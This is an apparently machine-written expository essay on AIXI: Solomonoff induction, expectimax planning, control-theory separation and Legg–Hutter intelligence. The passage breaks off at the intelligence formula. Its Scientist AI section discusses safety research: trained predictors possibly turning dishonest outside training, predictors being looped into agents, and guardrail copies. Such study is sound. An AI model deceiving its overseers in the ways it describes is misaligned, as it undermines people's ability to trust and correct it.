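# AIXI as Solomonoff Induction plus Reward Planning: Are Knowing and Acting Separable?

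## How AIXI combines a universal predictor with a reward-maximising planner

AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as it can in a world it does not know beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), which combined two older theories. Decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that already knows the probabilities governing its world. Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction, gives good probabilities to an observer who starts without them, provided that the observer does not influence the data. AIXI is the decision theory formula with the true probabilities replaced by Solomonoff's.

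No computer can run AIXI, but it is worth studying because its definition is exact and has distinct parts for prediction and planning. For this agent, we can therefore address the old question of whether knowing can be separated from acting by examining an equation.

### The cycle of actions and percepts

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_t$ (a number). Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers) joined by two tapes. One tape carries actions to the environment and the other carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. Agent and environment are symmetrical except for the reward, which Hutter includes because humans will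 be the environment of such an agent and want to dictate to it what is good, not the other way round.

The history before step $t$ is the sequence $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. An environment is a rule $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ that gives the probability of the next percept given the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ that gives the probability of the next action given the history. The only firm restriction is that the environment must be chronological, meaning that a percept cannot depend on later actions.

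This set-up makes weaker assumptions than most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), which assumes that the latest observation reveals everything relevant about the state of the world, or that the rules of the world stay fixed. Hutter assumes neither, because he treats the whole history as the state. As a result, no state ever occurs twice in the agent's life, so the agent cannot learn by returning to the same situation and trying something else. Anything it carries over from one situation to another has to come from its hypotheses about the world.

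Rewards may be rare. In Hutter's chess example, the agent gets 1 for a won game and 0 at every other step, so it would play badly if it maximised only its next reward. It has to look ahead, which requires predictions.

### Solomonoff induction

Leave actions aside for a moment and consider someone who watches a sequence of symbols and wants to predict the next one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present the method as ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a special choice of starting beliefs. The predictor has a class of hypotheses, and each hypothesis $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(x)$ to every string $x$. Each also has a prior weight $w_\nu$, the degree of belief in it before any data. The predictor uses the weighted average of them all:

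$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

When a symbol arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave that symbol, then rescales the weights so they add up to one.

Suppose, for example, that the symbols are 0 and 1 and the predictor considers only three hypotheses: a 1-bit program that prints 1 forever, a 2-bit program that alternates 1 and 0, starting with 1, and a 3-bit description of a fair coin. These lengths are made up, since real ones depend on the programming language. Each hypothesis gets a weight of 2^(−length), which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 after rescaling so that they sum to 1. The first two symbols are then 1 and 0.

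| Hypothesis | Length | Prior | After "1" | After "1, 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 bit | 4/7 | 8/13 | 0 |
| Alternating 1, 0 | 2 bits | 2/7 | 4/13 | 8/9 |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/9 |

The first observation fits both deterministic programs, so a little probability shifts to them from the coin. The second observation eliminates the simplest hypothesis. The coin remains possible, as it would after any sequence, but its likelihood has halved with each symbol. Without having to choose a single hypothesis, the predictor now gives probability 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18 to the next symbol being 1.

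The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff answered the question that this procedure leaves open, namely which hypotheses to include and how to weigh them. His class holds everything computable. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, a reference computer that can run any program, and let $\ell(p)$ be the length of program $p$ in bits. Solomonoff's prior probability of a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

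where the sum runs over the (minimal) programs whose output begins with $x$. One way to read the weight: feed the machine coin flips in place of a program, and a particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Then $M(x)$ is simply the chance that a random program prints $x$ first. No computable hypothesis gets weight zero, which honours the ancient advice of Epicurus to keep every explanation that fits the facts, and short programs get most of the weight, which honours Occam's razor. The same $M$ also has the form of a Bayesian mixture in which each hypothesis $\nu$ has weight about $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Here $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. (Some programs stop printing or run on for ever in silence, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to slightly less than one. Specialists call such an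 object a semimeasure.)

For a deterministic sequence, the total probability that the predictor ever puts on wrong next symbols is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the weight of the true hypothesis in the mixture. The mixture gives the true sequence probability at least $w$, however long the sequence grows. That probability is the product of the probabilities $p$ given to the correct symbol at each step, so the sum of the $-\ln p$ terms is at most $\ln(1/w)$. The bound follows because the probability put on wrong symbols at each step is $1-p$, and $1-p \le -\ln p$. In the example, if the alternating program is the true one, the bound is $\ln(7/2)$, about 1.25, and the actual total over an infinite run is about 0.84, most of it from the second symbol.

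With the universal weights the bound becomes $K \ln 2$, or about 0.69 for each bit of complexity. A deterministic law that takes 1,000 bits to write down costs at most about 693 in total error, over an infinite future. For random sequences of zeros and ones with a computable distribution $\mu$, Solomonoff proved the corresponding result in 1978:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + O(1).$$

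An infinite sum of squares can only stay finite if its terms shrink to zero, so the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones.

The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur, and Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, points out that prediction stays occasionally poor at time steps that have short descriptions. The choice of reference machine $U$ also matters. Changing $U$ changes complexities only by a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, because for any string, however intricate, somebody can design a universal machine on which it counts as simple. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a philosophical nuisance and assume a "natural" machine, but concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". Hutter ranks finding such a definition as the most important, and probably the hardest, of the open problems about induction that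 he collects.

A predictor like this can already guide decisions, as long as the decisions don't affect the data. Hutter's lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence* give the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. Carrying an umbrella incurs a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while wearing sunglasses incurs no loss in the sun and a loss of 1 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/8. The decision-maker needs only that probability from the forecaster, because the choice changes neither tomorrow's weather nor how informative it is. In this setting, Hutter proved that a decision-maker who relies on Solomonoff's predictor does almost as well as one who knows the true probabilities. The average extra loss per decision shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of decisions. He also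 states that no comparable bound can hold for agents whose actions change what happens next.

### Actions as inputs to the predictor

To serve such an agent, the predictor has to answer a different kind of question. Instead of "what comes next?" it needs to answer "what comes next if I do this?". Hutter's modification is small. He keeps the weights and gives each program the agent's actions on an input tape:

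$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The sum now runs over programs $q$ that turn the actions $a_1\ldots a_t$ into the percepts $e_1\ldots e_t$ one step at a time, without reading later actions. The double bar indicates that $\xi$ assigns probabilities to percepts and takes actions as given. Some later agents use mixtures that also predict the agent's own actions. Random environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic programs.

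This $\xi$ is the universal mixture, and it contains everything AIXI knows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the agent's "world model" for planning, which is fair as long as the term is understood to mean an average over all possible worlds rather than a model of one.

A simulated maze in *AIXI Tutorial Part II* (Aslanides and Everitt, 2018) shows this updating on a small scale. A robot receives a penalty of 1 for each move and 5 for bumping into a wall. One tile looks empty but gives a reward of 100 with some fixed probability at each step. The robot knows the layout and this probability but not which tile gives the reward, so its hypotheses are the possible positions, all equally likely at the start. When it stands on a tile and gets no reward, that tile loses weight. When it gets the reward, all the weight moves to that tile. The weights of unvisited tiles change only through the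 rescaling, since the robot has received no percept that bears on them directly.

Solomonoff's convergence proof carries over to $\xi$ almost unchanged, with the actions as what Hutter calls "pure spectators". Hutter noted in his 2000 report, however, that convergence is guaranteed only along the history that actually occurs, not along alternatives the agent might have pursued. Under this on-policy convergence, the predictions become right about the consequences of what the agent does, but a planner needs to compare those consequences with the consequences of doing something else.

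On a pure prediction task, AIXI behaves exactly like Solomonoff's predictor if its class of hypotheses contains only environments that ignore the agent's actions. With the full class, the two can differ. The ability to act complicates even pure prediction, because AIXI must first learn from experience that its outputs are guesses with no other effect. In 2009 Hutter could report only a weak bound, in a very restricted setting, on how well AIXI predicts with the full class.

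### Value, expectimax and the AIXI formula

The planning half comes from sequential decision theory. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards,

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \mathbf{E}^\pi_\nu\left[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t} r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right],$$

where $m$ is the horizon, the last step that counts, and $\gamma$, at most 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Hutter's original version has no discount and a fixed lifetime $m$.

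To find the best action, the agent works backwards from the horizon. At the last step, it would take the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it would take the action that is best given that it will choose well at the last step, and so on back to the present. Written forwards, the calculation alternates between a maximum over actions and an average over the percepts that might follow, until it reaches the horizon. This procedure, called expectimax, resembles a chess program's lookahead, except that it averages over chance where the chess program assumes the opponent's best reply.

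If the agent knew the true environment $\mu$, the averages would use $\mu$. AIXI uses $\xi$:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\underbrace{\left[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\right]}_{\text{“planning”}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{k=t}^{m}\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)}_{\text{“learning”}}$$

The labels are those of Aslanides and Everitt, who attach them to the same formula for a known environment. The product on the right is the probability of a whole run of future percepts, given the actions. By the chain rule it equals $\xi(e_{1:m}\|a_{1:m})$ divided by $\xi(e_{<t}\|a_{<t})$. The divisor concerns only the past, which no action can now change, so it drops out of the comparison. Substitute the sum over programs, set $\gamma$ to 1, and the result is the single line in which Hutter usually states AIXI:

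$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The labels are useful, but they make the split between prediction and planning look cleaner than it is, as a small calculation shows. An agent has two levers and two pulls, and it receives a reward of 0 or 1 after each pull. It considers three environments, with the same weights as before. In the first (4/7), the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever always gives 0. In the second (2/7), the levers are reversed. In the third (1/7), each pull gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, whichever lever the agent chooses.

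Suppose it pulls left. The pull pays with probability 4/7 + 1/14 = 9/14. If it does, the posterior is 8/9 for "left pays" and 1/9 for the coin, so the agent should pull left again and will succeed with probability 17/18. If it does not, the posterior is 4/5 for "right pays" and 1/5 for the coin, so the agent should switch and will succeed with probability 9/10. Pulling left first is therefore worth

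$$\tfrac{9}{14} + \tfrac{9}{14}\cdot\tfrac{17}{18} + \tfrac{5}{14}\cdot\tfrac{9}{10} = \tfrac{11}{7} \approx 1.57.$$

Pulling right first and then responding in the same sensible way gives an expected reward of 9/7, about 1.29. An agent that fixed both pulls in advance could also expect at most 9/7.

Expectimax counts the value of learning from the first pull before the agent has pulled anything. This value is the difference in expected reward between fixing both pulls in advance and choosing the second after seeing the result of the first. Expectimax can include it because, at each branch of the tree, the planner uses the predictor as updated on both the real history and that branch's imagined percepts. The agent therefore plans for how future percepts would change its beliefs, instead of relying on a finished model from a separate learning module. The predictor and planner can still be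 written as separate factors, but the planner needs a predictor that can give predictions after any possible history.

In the 2000 report, Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model, apart from a slight dependence on the reference machine. Later work on acting agents has contested this judgement. Constant discounting gives the agent a fixed effective horizon. Hutter also considers discounting by a power of the time step, which makes the agent look ahead about as far as it has already lived. He finds this somewhat appealing because people seldom plan ahead for more than about as many years as they have already lived.

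AIXI's formula cannot be computed exactly because it includes a sum over programs. Calculating that sum would require knowing which programs ever print a given string, and no algorithm can decide that in general. AIXI's actions are limit-computable, meaning that some procedure approaches the right answer if it runs for ever but gives no signal when it has arrived. The planner adds further difficulties, and the predictor and planner need not be uncomputable to the same degree. The same obstacle affects Legg–Hutter intelligence, which scores agents by their average value across all computable environments and which AIXI maximises by definition.

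### Where the construction came from

Solomonoff published his theory in 1964, in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*. The decision theory is older. Hutter traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book formalised expected utility, and to Richard Bellman, who in 1957 gave the equations for optimal choice over many steps. According to Hutter, the two fields were unconnected before he joined them. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), which shares its title with the slides, developed the theory at length. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), a 500-page textbook, updates it and also covers programs that approximate AIXI.

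In his December 2000 report, Hutter wrote that "we expect" AIXI to be universally optimal, by analogy with the results for prediction. Nine years later he wrote that AIXI was optimal in some senses but that a convincing notion of optimality was still missing. Even so, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI is still considered the theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, mainly because its hypotheses cover the most general environments.

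AIXI can also be derived in different ways. Hutter starts with the planner for a known world $\mu$ and replaces $\mu$ with $\xi$. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) instead derives Solomonoff induction from four general principles, and AIXI from extended versions of them. In that derivation, acting is the general case of rational choice, and prediction is the special case where the only choice is a program that minimises a loss. Both derivations lead to the same agent, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether prediction or planning is more basic.

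### Three meanings of "separable"

Much of the disagreement about whether AIXI separates knowing from acting comes from people answering different questions.

AIXI's predictor and planner can almost be defined independently of each other. The definition of $\xi$ contains no instruction to maximise anything, and expectimax accepts any environment. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, treats the hypothesis class and the prior as two settings of a general Bayesian agent, with AIXI as the case where the class contains every computable environment. Reward complicates this separation because it arrives inside the percept. The predictor therefore has to predict it along with everything else, and the planner contributes only the instruction to add rewards up.

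Separability in learning concerns whether what an agent learns depends on its goal. The weather forecaster learns the same things from the sky with or without an umbrella. The robot in the maze learns mostly about the tiles it has stood on, which it chose for the rewards it expected there. An agent's predictor and planner can therefore be cleanly defined as two parts while its goal still shapes what it knows.

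The predictor and the planner are separable in construction if engineers can build them independently and replace one without changing the other. Nobody can build AIXI itself, but its approximations provide some evidence. The textbook by Hutter and colleagues describes an approximation that uses context tree weighting, a data-compression method, for Bayesian updating. For planning, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of enumerating them. The two algorithms have separate origins and work together, so assembly from parts is possible. A harder test is whether a predictor built on its own stays accurate in the futures that a strong planner will seek out.

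## The view that knowing and acting are two separate parts

One argument that knowing and acting are separate is that Hutter built AIXI by joining two finished theories, one of prediction and one of planning. Each theory had its own theorems before anyone combined them, which would be odd if knowing and acting were a single activity.

### Swapping one part and keeping the other

One way to check whether a machine has two separate parts is to replace one and see whether the other still works. Suppose we replace $\xi$ with the true environment $\mu$. The formula then describes an agent that knows the rules of its world from the start, and Hutter calls this agent AI$\mu$. The planner is unchanged, and no other policy earns more expected reward in $\mu$ than AI$\mu$ does.

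In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) kept AIXI's planner but replaced Solomonoff's prior with his Speed Prior, and called the resulting agent AIS. The Speed Prior favours data that a computer can produce quickly, whereas Solomonoff's prior favours data with a short description. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, the Speed Prior allows a computer to make predictions to any chosen accuracy. These predictions still converge to the true probabilities if the Speed Prior gives the true environment enough weight.

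Hutter also did the opposite, keeping the predictor and changing the task. In sequence prediction, the action is a guess at the next bit, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. An agent that knows $\mu$ guesses the more likely bit, however far ahead it plans, because its guesses don't affect later bits. In a game such as chess, the environment is the opponent. If the agent knows that its opponent is perfect, expectimax becomes minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. With $\xi$ in place of $\mu$, the agent has to learn the game from its results. Hutter expects it to learn first which moves are illegal (if making one loses the game at once), then how to put off losing, and only later how to win.

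His third task, finding the minimum of an unknown function, shows what the planner contributes. Suppose a function gives each of two inputs a value from 1 to 4, with all 16 possible functions equally likely. The agent tries the first input and gets 2. The second input has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stays with the first input forever. An agent that minimises the total over many tries tests the second input if more than two tries remain after the test. Testing adds 0.5 to the total on average, but with probability 1/4 it reveals a value of 1, which reduces the total by 1 for each later try. Both agents start with the same beliefs and differ only in how far ahead they plan.

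The fourth task, supervised learning, best supports the split between knowing and acting. The agent sees pairs, such as an object and its name, and sometimes sees an object with a question mark and earns a reward for supplying the name. Hutter argues that the short programs that explain these observations must already encode the relation between objects and names, whatever the rewards are. The agent needs rewards only to learn that it should supply the missing name when it sees a question mark. Learning this takes a small, fixed amount of information, however complicated the relation is. Without the examples, the agent would have to learn the whole relation from rewards, which often carry much less than one bit each. Hutter offers a plausibility argument rather than a theorem, but it describes an agent that acquires knowledge before it has any use for it.

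The swaps weaken the error bound that Hutter could prove. The bound for Solomonoff's predictor grows in proportion to the complexity $K$ of a deterministic sequence, but for AIXI with the full class of environments, looking one step ahead, he could only prove a bound proportional to $2^K$. For a sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, the first bound is in the tens and the second is around a million. Each error by Solomonoff's predictor eliminates half of the programs, while an error by AIXI is only certain to eliminate one. Hutter suspects that the weakness lies in the proof, since he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes that many errors.

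### Beliefs and preferences in decision theory

The split is older than AIXI. Expected-utility theory tells an agent to choose the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of the result of $a$ in that state. The first factor represents what the agent believes and the second what it wants.

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave this formula a basis in behaviour in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from a person's preferences between acts, without assuming probabilities or utilities, and proved that if those preferences satisfy seven postulates, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. The probabilities are then unique, and so are the utilities apart from their zero and unit. Under one postulate, if you would rather stake a £10 prize on rain than on a coin landing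 heads, you must have the same preference when the prize is £1,000 or a holiday. Your choice then reveals something about rain that does not depend on the prize.

In a 1971 letter to Savage, the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a problem with inferring beliefs from behaviour. Suppose a farmer thinks a drought has probability 1/3, and money is worth twice as much to him in a drought. He will accept the same small bets on the weather as a neighbour who thinks a drought has probability 1/2 and values money equally in any weather. An observer can infer only the product of probability and utility from their bets. Savage could separate the two because he assumed that a prize is worth the same in every state. The problem doesn't affect AIXI's definition, because Hutter specifies the probabilities directly.

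Peter Sunehag and Hutter used Savage's approach in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. They place four demands on an agent's outward behaviour and derive its inner workings from them:

- Computability: the agent must make its prediction by choosing a program.
- Rationality: its choices must be consistent across different rewards.
- Indifference: its initial choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and the rewards.
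- Time consistency: an observation that fits the chosen program must not change the choice.

We can derive an agent's beliefs from the demand that it be rational. Consider bets that pay $r_j$ if program $j$ is the true one. A rational agent accepts any bet that cannot lose, accepts sums and positive multiples of acceptable bets, and is willing to take at least one side of every bet. If we draw the bets as points in space, the acceptable ones fill one side of a flat surface through the origin. The tilt of this surface gives a single set of weights $p_j$ for all bets, whatever their stakes, such that the agent accepts whenever $\sum_j p_j r_j$ is positive. For example, an agent that is only just willing to risk losing 1 if the day is dry to win 3 if it rains must give rain a probability of 1/4.

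Time consistency then requires the agent to update by Bayes' rule, and indifference sets the starting weights. Those weights depend on how the items are coded. In the paper's example, a code that first separates vegetables from fruit and then apples from oranges gives a carrot probability 1/2 and each of the two fruits 1/4. If every item has its own symbol, each gets 1/3. For programs, the reference machine serves as the code.

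Sunehag and Hutter reach AIXI by replacing sequences with environments and guesses with policies. If policy $i$ earns total reward $R_{ij}$ in environment $j$, the agent chooses the policy with the highest $\sum_j p_j R_{ij}$. The beliefs $p_j$ do not refer to the policies or the rewards.

This result has two limits. The proof assumes that the stakes shrink towards zero for environments far down the list, which Sunehag and Hutter concede is somewhat restrictive. It also adds rewards together as if they already measured utility, so it derives only beliefs, while Savage derived both beliefs and utilities. A sceptic could add that any derivation of beliefs from choices makes belief look like a disposition to act. That may be right about what beliefs are, but a defender of the separation between knowing and acting needs only the weaker claim that one set of beliefs serves every goal.

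### A control problem in which the split is exact

In control theory, Joseph and Tou proved a stronger result in 1961, a separation theorem for systems with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. For these systems, an engineer can design the best estimator without knowing the cost and the best controller without knowing the noise, and the two together are optimal.

Take a ship that should stay on a straight line. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the line, $u_t$ the navigator's correction and $y_t$ the reading of an imperfect position gauge:

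$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t.$$

The current pushes the ship by a random amount $w_t$ with variance 1, and the gauge has a random error $v_t$ with variance 6. Each step adds a penalty of $x_t^2 + 2u_t^2$ for distance from the line and steering effort. The navigator wants the lowest average penalty over a long voyage.

The estimator is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It predicts the ship's position, takes a reading, and moves its estimate a fraction $K$ of the way from the prediction to the reading. ($K$ here is the filter's gain, not complexity.) Let $P$ be the variance of the prediction error. A reading reduces the variance to $6P/(P+6)$, and the current then adds 1. In the long run these effects balance, so $P = 6P/(P+6) + 1$, which gives $P = 3$ and a gain of $K = P/(P+6) = 1/3$. This calculation doesn't use the steering cost.

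To find the controller, we pretend that the navigator can see the true position $x$. The part of the future cost that depends on $x$ then has the form $Sx^2$. Working backwards from the end of the voyage, as expectimax does, gives $S = 1 + 2S/(2+S)$, so $S = 2$. The best correction is $-Lx$, with $L = S/(2+S) = 1/2$. Neither noise variance appears in this calculation.

According to the theorem, a navigator who cannot see the true position should use the filter's estimate instead. If the filter predicts 3 metres and the gauge reads 9, the estimate is 5 and the correction is −2.5. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the problem at a time.

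| Problem | Filter gain $K$ | Control gain $L$ | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Better gauge (error variance 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Costlier steering ($6u_t^2$) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5 |

The better gauge changes only the filter, and a higher penalty on steering changes only the controller. But even in this problem, the value of knowledge depends on the goal, and so does whether to buy the better gauge. The gauge reduces the penalty by 1 per step here, but would reduce it by 10 if each unit of squared distance carried a penalty of 10.

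The theorem assumes linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Because the dynamics are linear and the navigator knows the effect of each correction, the filter can subtract that effect completely. The error in the estimate then has a variance of 2 after each reading, whatever the navigator does. Because the cost is quadratic, its expected value is the cost at the estimated position plus a constant for the uncertainty, and the constant doesn't affect the choice of correction. With Gaussian noise, the best possible filter is a simple linear one, the Kalman filter. With other noise, the navigator should still steer by the average position given all the readings, but the Kalman filter may no longer compute it.

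Separation also requires the navigator to remember every reading. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen constructed a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem with two controllers, in which the second does not know what the first observed. The best linear rules are no longer optimal because the first controller's action also serves as a signal to the second. The navigator must also know the equations. If the strength of the rudder were unknown, a sharp turn would also help the navigator estimate it, and the problem would become one of dual control.

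AIXI does not know the equations that govern its environment, so the theorem does not apply to it, but a weaker separation does. In 1965, Karl Johan Åström showed that, when an agent cannot see the full state of a known system, the past matters to its decisions only through the probabilities it now gives to each state. Bayes' rule updates those probabilities from the actions and observations, without reference to cost. AIXI's weights on programs serve the same purpose. But its planner, unlike the navigator, has to consider how each action would change the weights, as in the example of the two levers.

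### Predictors without goals

If knowledge does not require a goal, it should be possible to build a system that has only knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system for safety and calls it Scientist AI. It has two components. A world model generates theories that explain the data and weights them by Bayesian probability, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

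Bengio and colleagues divide agency into goal-directedness, intelligence, and the ability to act on the world. They argue that dangerous agency needs all three, so a highly intelligent system can still be safe if it has no goals and can do little except answer questions. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give double weight to errors on one class. Bengio and colleagues also rely on the fact that each question has one correct probability under a given world model. A system that approaches this probability cannot choose an answer for its effects.

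They accept that a user could undo the separation by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. This would turn a predictor and a loop into an agent, much as Hutter assembled AIXI. They therefore want a second copy of the system to act as a guardrail that blocks answers too likely to cause harm.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues developed the proposal into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the predictor treats human statements as evidence to explain rather than learning to imitate the people who made them. They also require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Any planning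 takes place in separate code that people can inspect.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. The second is the factor by which training can raise that share. To use invented figures, a share of one in a billion and a factor of 1,000 would give a bound of one in a million. The theorem does not show that the two numbers are small. To support that claim, they argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are rare by chance, and that training gives no signal in favour of such errors.

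This is progress on the theory, but the method for labelling the data exists only as a list of requirements. The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

A more basic doubt is whether training for accuracy produces a system without goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which reports the system's own best guess. Rewarding correct answers may still produce an agent that is dishonest in situations unlike its training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that their system must express its reasoning in statements with consistent probabilities, which would make deception hard to sustain. They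 concede that this does not fully solve the problem, since some internal beliefs may never appear in words.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If a forecast of a bank run would start one and a forecast of calm would prevent it, either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use the predictor to work out the effects of each forecast, and the separate code then chooses one by explicit rules. That keeps the predictor free of goals, but the complete system still has to choose a forecast before publishing one.

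Knowing and acting can therefore be defined separately, since the same predictor can serve different tasks and the same planner can use different predictors. In the ship problem, learning is also fully separate from acting, because no correction affects how well the navigator knows the position, but most environments in AIXI's class do not guarantee this. Whether the two parts can be built separately remains open, since the proposals for Scientist AI describe how to build a predictor without goals but do not yet show that training will produce one.

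## The view that intelligence is success at earning reward

A predictor without goals, such as Scientist AI, could know a great deal about the world and do nothing with it. Whether it is intelligent depends on the definition. The best-known definition from work on AIXI ties intelligence to the pursuit of goals, so knowledge counts only as far as it helps an agent reach them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) based this definition on how psychologists describe human intelligence and turned it into a formula that applies to any machine.

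### What ten definitions have in common

Legg and Hutter start from ten definitions of human intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described it as a faculty of judgement and of adapting to circumstances. Others defined it as the capacity to learn or profit by experience, or the ability to solve new problems. Robert Sternberg called it your skill in achieving whatever you want in life, such as good grades or success at basketball.

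These definitions all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Success or profit implies a goal, though the goal may vary between individuals. The emphasis on learning and new situations implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings beforehand. Legg and Hutter combine these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

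Some of this agreement comes from selection, since Legg and Hutter chose ten definitions that they thought took a similar perspective. They then try to accommodate definitions that don't. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as a general capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, so a machine could be intelligent through abilities that humans lack. A psychologist defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity, which raises the question of whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows, because solving a hard problem at once may only show experience, and solving it eventually may only take a vast number of guesses.

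The hardest definition to accommodate is V. A. C. Henmon's from 1921: "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed." Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They accept that an agent may need a lot of knowledge to do well in some environments, but argue that it must also be able to use that knowledge for some purpose. They suggest that information without a number of effective uses is merely data.

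They concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, but its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) take a similar position in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*. They don't deny that intelligence may be partly "contemplative", but they cannot conceive of how to measure it in an agent that never pursues a goal. This is a reason to leave goalless knowledge out of a test, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is impossible.

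### Why the goal takes the form of a reward

If intelligence requires a goal, an agent's designers could build one in, but then each agent would have only one goal. They could also explain the goal in words, but this assumes a command of language that even dogs and cats lack. Legg and Hutter instead give the agent a signal that indicates how good its current situation is, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. The dog's goal is, in a narrow sense, always to get more treats, but it is flexible in a broader sense because the trainer decides which tricks earn them.

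The agent has to discover what earns rewards, so a low score may mean that it couldn't do the task or that it never worked out what the task was. Legg and Hutter accept that this makes results harder to interpret. They also say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, since the universe itself doesn't assign rewards. For simplicity, they make this system part of the environment, so specifying the environment is enough to set a test.

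### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$, which others call Legg–Hutter intelligence, as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu.$$

Here $V^\pi_\mu$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, and $E$ is the class of environments considered.

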